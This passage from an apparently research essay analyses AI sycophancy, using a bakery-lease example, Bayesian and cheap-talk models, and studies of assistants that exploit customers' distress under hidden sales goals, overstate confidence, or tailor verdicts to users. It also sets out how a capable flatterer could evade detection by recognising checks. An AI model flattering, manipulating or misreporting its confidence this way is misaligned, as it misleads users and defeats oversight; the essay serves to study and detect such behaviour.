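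Training on real users' reactions has so far produced a cruder result. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model partly on predictions of which replies would receive a heart emoji. In a live trial, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Its tone became more positive and bubbly, and its helpfulness score fell. When pushed too far, the training produced repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Many users would notice a stock phrase like this. The researchers did not report testing whether the model also gave different users different verdicts.

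Researchers disagree about how much of today's sycophancy comes from user approval. Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) and found that users gave more thumbs-up than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human ratings in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) and found that people only slightly preferred the more validating of two replies, and often did so where agreement was appropriate. They trace sycophancy mainly to earlier stages of training, in which a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example replies.

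These findings are compatible because a model could pick up a general habit of agreeing from its early training and still learn from users' ratings whom to agree with. Williams and colleagues showed that such learning is possible, but nobody has shown that it has happened in a commercial assistant.

Some models can adapt to a person's weaknesses without special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave customer-service assistants a hidden sales goal. In one case, a customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant always recommended the refund when it had no sales goal, but when it had one, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

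Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles in this way. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never pursued the hidden goal. The assistants were selling rather than flattering, but a flatterer would need the same ability to turn a personal detail into a reason that suits its aim.

### Adapting the tone and adapting the verdict

Much personalisation is useful, and a sincere adviser does plenty of it. Suppose the first bakery makes £40,000 a year, the second would make £30,000 before rent, and the rent would be £70,000. The two shops together would then make nothing (40,000 + 30,000 − 70,000 = 0). Three owners ask an assistant about this plan:

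- A nervous owner who has never signed a commercial lease gets a gentle reply. It praises the location, explains what a lease commits a tenant to, and advises against signing at this rent.
- An owner with twenty years' experience gets two lines: the rent takes all the profit, so negotiate or walk away.
- An owner who has dreamed of a second shop since childhood learns that the plan is sound and that a market stall would be a sensible trial.

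The first two replies differ in warmth, length and technical detail but give the same verdict. The third gives a different verdict because of the owner's dream, even though the dream doesn't affect the rent.

Personal information is sometimes a good reason to change a verdict. The same lease may be a reasonable risk for an owner who has £150,000 in savings and is content to earn nothing for two years while the neighbourhood grows. Under the counterfactual definition, the savings are among the plan's merits, *m*, while the dream is among the listener's hopes, *h*. An assistant that remembers both should consider the savings in reaching its verdict and use the dream only in deciding how to express that verdict.

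The boundary is harder to see when a reply keeps the right verdict but buries it, for example by mentioning the rent in the last line, after four paragraphs about the charming location. In practice, the assistant has changed more than its tone if the nervous owner and the experienced one would finish reading with different ideas of what the rent does to their profits.

Making a model's tone warmer can also affect its answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained for warmth had error rates 7.6 percentage points higher on ordinary questions and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and well-being, argues that models trained on people's preferences learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement. A developer who wants only a kinder tone therefore has to check the model's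 answers too.

### What private tailoring takes away from a listener

An office flatterer has to treat people differently in front of witnesses, and Vonk's participants judged someone slimy after seeing such differences. An assistant's users see only their own conversations, so they can't compare its replies to different people and notice that it approves of everyone's plans.

Tailoring can also remove the stock phrases that ChatGPT users learned to recognise. An assistant could call one person's plan promising, tell another that the figures are mostly right, and simply help a third draft the lease. None of them would see the same compliment often enough to suspect it.

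Many users noticed the April 2025 update because the model's manner changed within days. An assistant that learns about someone gradually may never change so abruptly.

People notice that an assistant is adapting to them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some chatbots received summaries of the earlier conversations or of a survey about the participant, and others received no information about them. Participants clearly recognised when a chatbot was personalised. After the first day, they were less willing to take advice from the personalised chatbots than from the others, but the gap narrowed over the following days.

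This suggests that personalisation can make people wary for a while. However, the researchers did not design the chatbots to flatter, and they did not ask participants whether the chatbots seemed sincere. A person can feel that an assistant knows them well without realising that its opinion of their plan depends on what it knows. The rate at which people revealed personal details also grew faster with the chatbot that remembered earlier days, which would give a flatterer more information to use.

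Software that reads only one conversation has the same difficulty as the user. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to spot replies that exploited a customer's situation, and the programs were right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%. The exploitative replies openly used the customer's distress or poverty as an argument. If an assistant used such knowledge only to decide what to leave out, the text might contain nothing for a detector to find.

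### What works against a tailored flatterer

An assistant can misjudge its user. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT 4.1 Mini's picture of a student's politics was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for only 45%. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports that systems that inferred a user's traits from conversation got about 40% of the benefit of being told them directly. An assistant with an old note about the owner's dream might praise the second shop warmly after the owner had started looking for reasons to drop it. The owner would have good reason to wonder why the assistant was so enthusiastic.

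Models also vary their style less than a perfect flatterer would. In the same paper, systems adapted well to outgoing or anxious users but hardly at all to introverted or calm ones, even when told about these traits. A reserved person may therefore get an effusive manner that suits someone else, and find it insincere. Better models will probably make both kinds of mistake less often, so people can't depend on either to detect flattery from a system with superhuman social skill.

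Users can create a second audience for comparison. Noshin and colleagues found that some people tested ChatGPT by pretending to be someone else. The bakery's owner could ask a friend to submit the accounts from the friend's own login, or could start a conversation with memory switched off. If Jain and colleagues' estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro held, a user who asked about ten quarrels with and without the memory profile would get favourable verdicts on four or five more of them with it. The comparison would be less useful with GPT 4.1 Mini, which excused the user 73% of the time even with no background.

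Users who share conversations online could make the same comparison together, by submitting one plan several times from accounts with different histories.

Developers can see far more than any user. Sharma and colleagues used an automated system to rate their 1.5 million conversations, and found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand. But to protect privacy they analysed each conversation separately, so they could not track how an assistant's verdicts changed as it learned about one person. They also could not compare its replies when users who hoped for different answers asked the same question.

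A developer can make that comparison without reading anyone's messages by inventing users, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did. The developer can give the assistant the same bakery accounts with a thousand different user profiles and count how often it mentions the rent.

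## A calculation: what a listener can infer when the flatterer makes no mistakes

A developer can test an assistant on a thousand invented users, but the bakery's owner has only one reply and must decide how far to believe it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the most the owner could conclude from that reply. The share of good plans and the sums of money below are invented, so the pattern matters more than the exact results.

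### From laboratory rates to odds

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears when a suspicion is true than when it is false. In the experiments Bond and DePaulo pooled, judges called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive, a ratio of about 1.2.

Suppose the owner initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant's approval is insincere, and can tell sincere praise from insincere praise about as well as people can tell truths from lies. If the reply seems insincere, the odds of insincerity rise from 1 to 1.2, a probability of about 55%. If it seems sincere, the probability falls to about 46%.

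Raising a 50% suspicion to 90% would take twelve independent impressions of insincerity in a row. Impressions of one assistant are hardly independent, because a manner that wins the owner's trust once will probably win it again.

A flatterer that makes no mistakes gives the same impression whether or not its praise is sincere, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A 50% suspicion of insincerity stays at 50%, and a 10% suspicion stays at 10%, however carefully the listener studies the wording. This follows from the definition of a perfect flatterer, not from evidence about any real system. The listener's initial suspicion can still be useful.

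### Discounting without catching anyone

Suppose a share *p* of all business plans are good. Honest advisers praise only the good ones, while a share *f* of advisers praise everything, in exactly the same words. The chance that a praised plan is good is then:

P(good given praise) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* = 0.4, 40 plans in every 100 are good, and every adviser praises them. If half the advisers are flatterers, 30 of the 60 bad plans also get praise. Of the 70 praised plans, 40 (57%) are good.

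| Share of advisers who praise everything (*f*) | Chance that a praised plan is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 1 | 40% |

A listener who knows *f* can therefore calculate how much weight praise deserves even without finding a flaw in it, which is a numerical form of motive-based discounting.

How far an owner can trust praise depends on their estimate of *f*. An owner who thinks one adviser in ten is a flatterer, when five in ten are, will be 87% sure that a praised plan is good, although only 57% of praised plans are. Someone who knew how many plans were good could work out *f* from the overall rate of praise. If 40% of plans are good and 70% get praise, half of the bad ones must be getting praise. A consumer group with a few hundred plans could make this estimate, but a person who has seen four verdicts on their own plans could not.

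People may also be wrong about *p*. Targets of flattery have reasons to think well of themselves, and an owner who believes that 70% of their plans are good will be 82% sure that a plan is good after hearing it praised, even if they correctly estimate that half of advisers flatter.

### A flatterer that holds back

Flattering everyone is a poor strategy against a listener who knows about it. Suppose the owner will open the second shop only if they are at least 70% sure that the plan is good. If every adviser praises everything, praise leaves the owner only 40% sure, and the shop never opens. The flatterer would do better to condemn some of the bad plans.

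*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how much a persuader can influence a listener who knows the persuader's aim. In its example, a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out but must report the result truthfully. The best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

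The same reasoning applies to the bakery. If every adviser is a flatterer that praises all the good plans and a share *q* of the bad ones, praise is just convincing enough when:

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*q*) = 0.7, which gives *q* ≈ 0.29

For 100 plans, the three kinds of adviser compare as follows:

| Adviser | Good plans praised | Bad plans praised | Chance that a praised plan is good | Shops opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
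| Honest | 40 | 0 | 100% | 40 |
| Flatterer that holds back | 40 | 17 | 70% | 57 |
| Flatterer that praises everything | 40 | 60 | 40% | 0 |

This is calibrated agreement spread over many replies. The flatterer becomes more believable by condemning some plans, as well as by making small criticisms of the plans it approves.

Owners who understand all this still open 17 shops that they should not. Their choice is rational, because each praised plan has a 70% chance of being good. Suppose a good shop gains £15,000 and a bad one loses £35,000, which makes 70% the break-even point. Honest advice would earn 100 owners £600,000 in total (40 × £15,000). With the flatterer's advice, they lose £595,000 on the bad shops (17 × £35,000), which cancels almost all of that gain and leaves them almost no better off than if they had never asked.

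But the flatterer criticizes only bad plans in this model, so an owner who hears "don't open" can be sure the plan is bad.

The calculation also shows a limit on what superhuman social skill could achieve. Across all the replies owners might receive, a rational owner's belief that the plan is good must average 40%, the true share of good plans. Praise that leaves owners 70% sure can therefore reach at most 57% of them, because 0.57 × 0.7 is about 0.4. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating would gain the sender more. To get more than 57% of owners to open shops, the AI would have to make them underestimate how often it praises bad plans, or make them willing to open when they are less than 70% sure.

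### If nothing holds the flatterer to its policy

Those results assume that the listener knows the flatterer's policy and that the flatterer keeps to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that this is a strong assumption but give cases where it roughly holds, such as a school with a fixed grading policy. A trained language model is a little like the school because, until the next update, it handles millions of requests in much the same way, and someone could measure how often it praises bad plans. But its users seldom know that rate, and the developer can change it without telling them.

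*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a different theory suits chatbots better, because a chatbot sees the user's material before it replies and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. Economists call this situation cheap talk, meaning that the speaker can send any message without direct penalty and the listener can't check it.

Cheap talk is much worse for a flatterer that always wants the same thing. Nothing stops it from praising a bad plan once it has seen one, so a rational owner expects praise every time and ignores it. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give this as a standard case in which no informative communication can last. As a result, the flatterer opens no shops, compared with the 57 it could open by keeping to a policy.

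An adviser with a milder bias can still convey some information. In the model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the adviser knows a value between 0 and 1, such as the quality of a plan, and wants the listener's estimate to be too high by a fixed amount *b*. Precise statements are not credible, because the adviser would inflate them, but statements that only place the value in a broad category can be credible. The maximum number of categories falls as the bias grows, from seven at *b* = 0.01 to four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. At 0.25 or above there is only one category, so the listener learns nothing about the value from what the adviser says.

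With a bias of 0.12, the two categories are "weak", for the bottom 26% of plans, and "good", for the rest. The listener takes each word to mean the middle of its range, a quality of about 0.13 for "weak" and 0.63 for "good". For a plan exactly on the border, the adviser would like the listener to believe 0.38. Both estimates are 0.25 away from that, so the adviser has no reason to switch words, as it would if the categories were finer.

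Even a speaker whose motives are obvious can sometimes be informative. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) describe a think tank advising a lawmaker who doesn't know which of two reforms is good and which is bad. The think tank would like either reform to pass but prefers the second. If the lawmaker always followed its advice, it would be tempted to recommend the second every time. In equilibrium, it recommends the second reform whenever that one is good and a third of the time when it isn't, and the lawmaker follows recommendations of the second reform only half the time. The think tank then gains equally from either recommendation, so it is no longer tempted to always recommend the second. The lawmaker can believe the think tank's advice only if its recommendations of the second reform are less reliable.

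They also consider a seller who wants to make a sale but doesn't mind which product the buyer chooses. Such a seller can credibly tell the buyer which product is best. By the same logic, an owner may learn more by asking an assistant which of two sites is better than by asking whether to open at all, provided the assistant can't tell which site the owner prefers.

Current models do not behave like the advisers in these theories. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models a value and a payoff that rewarded exaggeration. The models mostly stated the true value plus the bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it. Their messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows. Some could do better when prompted. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave a correct category in 20% to 99% of messages once they were told how many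 categories to use. These were numerical games in which the researchers stated the bias openly, so they are weak evidence about flattery that a model learned in training.

The advisers discussed so far want the listener to act, but *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how flattery can arise in someone with no stake in the decision. As Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model, a boss pays a worker to estimate some quantity and has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody ever learns the true value, she can reward the worker only for coming close to her estimate. The worker then has a reason to report what he thinks she already believes.

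Training on thumbs-up ratings creates much the same incentive when users can't tell whether advice is good. Prendergast finds that firms may do best to avoid incentive pay to keep workers honest, although this gives workers less reason to work hard. A developer who stopped using approval ratings would face a similar trade-off, since the ratings also reward clear, useful replies.

### Learning how much an assistant flatters

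Real users have to estimate how much an assistant flatters them while learning about the world from its replies. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who do this perfectly. Each user was unsure whether a claim was true and had up to 100 exchanges with a chatbot. In some exchanges the chatbot reported a fact at random, and in the rest it chose whatever best supported the opinion the user had just expressed. The researchers counted how often users became at least 99% sure of something false.

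Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic did this much less often than users who did not. But when between 10% and 50% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, informed users still did it more often than users of an impartial chatbot. At higher rates they did it less, because they noticed the sycophancy and stopped relying on the chatbot. Informed users were more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that could make facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect statistically.

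This qualifies the claim that a listener can discount praise even when the flatterer makes no mistakes. The listener needs a good estimate of *f*, and a moderate flatterer that tells only truths makes *f* hard to estimate, even for a simulated user with perfect logic.

People usually do worse than that. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove that someone who wrongly treats evidence chosen to fit their theory as a fair sample will grow more confident without getting closer to the truth. They then ran an experiment in which 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was "even numbers". After each guess, a chatbot supplied another example.

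When the examples came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, about the same as with a chatbot told to confirm each guess. Most people apparently did not allow for the way the chatbot chose its examples. People have little reason to fool themselves about a number puzzle, so self-regard can't be the whole reason they fail to make this kind of allowance.

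Users may also know how much to discount praise but not want to. Naveed and Fain's most accurate chatbot persona satisfied people least and was more likely than the ordinary version to leave them less confident in their opinions. Unlike the Bayesian listener, who cares only about being right, a real user may also enjoy hearing that the plan is good.

### The price of blanket suspicion

Owners could protect themselves from flattery by ignoring all praise, but whether that is sensible depends on how common flatterers are. If one adviser in ten praises everything, 46 of 100 plans get praise and six of those are bad. Acting on the praise would earn the owners £600,000 and cost them £210,000, so by ignoring it they would forgo a net gain of £390,000. If half of the advisers are flatterers, acting on praise would lose the owners £450,000, so ignoring it is better. Owners who act on praise break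 even when the share of flatterers, *f*, is about 0.29.

Even justified suspicion only limits the damage. The owners avoid opening bad shops, but 40 good shops never open either, so the owners miss out on the £600,000 that honest advice would have earned them.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) measures a loss of this kind. In its game, an AI agent reports how confident it is about a task, then earns a fee if the user hands it the task, whether or not it succeeds. Honest reporting can't last, because a user who believed every report would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate safely.

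The researchers then gave a language model the agent's role and told the model its real chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Its reports eliminated 68% of the potential gain from handing over tasks. A user who understood the exaggeration perfectly could recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information needed to recover the rest.

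A warning label can help people reach the right level of suspicion, but it can't supply the information that the praise lacks. The listener has to get that from evidence outside the reply.

### Checks that do not rely on slips

Several checks compare an assistant's verdicts with one another or with later events, so they can work even if every reply is flawless on its own. A capable flatterer's one way around them is to recognise the check and answer frankly.

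A user can hide who wrote a text, because an assistant can't favour the user's work if it doesn't know whose work it is. In *SycophancyEval*, one of the test sets that Naveed and Fain used, a model assesses the same text when the user claims to have written it and when the user denies writing it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models defer much less to an opinion introduced with "they believe" than to one introduced with "I believe".

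Asking the assistant to disregard the author is not enough. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4.1 and a smaller model. For decisions such as loans and promotions, they asked GPT-4.1 to answer as if it did not know the person's race and gender. This more than doubled the gap between its answers and those it gave when it really did not know. Sending the question, with the biasing details removed, to a fresh copy of the model worked far better and also greatly reduced sycophancy. Sometimes, though, the original model overrode the fresh copy's answer in the user's favour.

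Removing the owner's name would not be enough to hide them from a system with superhuman social skill, which might recognise them from their prose, their accounts or the street the shop is on. Someone else would have to put the figures into a plain table and submit it from an account with no history. The system could still guess that most people who submit a business plan want to hear that it is good. Hiding the author therefore protects against praise tailored to them, but not against a general tendency to praise plans.

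**Presenting the opposite side.** Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, told a small, older model that books are better than films, and it agreed 90% of the time. It disagreed about as often when told that films are better, so it had a stable preference for books, though the first result alone could be mistaken for flattery. On cats and dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took.

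The owner could do the same by having one person ask for help to open the shop and another ask for reasons to refuse. Suppose a flatterer approves 29% of bad plans for people who want to go ahead and condemns all of them for people who don't. One pair of requests about a bad plan would expose it 29% of the time, but ten pairs, each about a different bad plan, would produce at least one contradiction 97% of the time. Approving only some bad plans makes a flatterer more believable in any one conversation, but repeated comparisons can still expose it. As with users' improvised tests, the checker would have to allow for random variation between replies.

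For this to work, the system must be unable to link the two requests, and both must seem sincere. Current models show little sign of behaving differently when they are being tested, though a more capable system might. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, telling models that only a private grader would see their answers made little difference, even though a separate check confirmed that the models had understood this.

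A model can avoid flattering users by rarely accepting suggestions from anyone. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted suggestions from a more credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98%. To check whether the model responds to the plan's merits, the owner can also submit it with half the rent and see whether the verdict improves.

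Users could 'score' an adviser's past advice against outcomes, because whether a plan succeeds doesn't depend on how persuasive the advice was. If plans approved by an honest adviser succeed 85% of the time and a flatterer's succeed 70% of the time, a checker would need about 50 outcomes to have an 80% chance of telling the difference. Few people have that many outcomes of their own, so users would have to pool their results.

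The record would also be one-sided, because nobody learns how a rejected plan would have turned out. Arghal and colleagues show that an agent can exploit this by sounding less confident when it expects to fail, so that the user keeps the task and never sees the failure. A flatterer could be frank about sales forecasts, which users can check within months, and flatter people about their novels and marriages. The scoring would need to include ambiguous cases and ones that take a long time to resolve, chosen at random after the advice was given. It would also need to compare users who had hoped for different answers, since a low success rate alone could mean that the adviser was honest but not very good.

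**Comparing answers across users.** If 40 users all submitted the same plan to extend Jain and colleagues' comparison, the system might well notice and give them the same careful answer. The plans would therefore need to differ in town, trade and wording but keep the same relation between profit and rent.

An outside auditor could test for flattery using ordinary conversations instead of staged ones. The auditor would compare the system's verdicts on plans of similar quality from people who seemed to want different verdicts. The system would have no staged test to recognise. It might still flatter less whenever it knew that an audit was possible, but that would benefit users. The auditor would need permission to read private conversations, and an independent judgment of each plan's merits, because people with better plans may also sound more hopeful.
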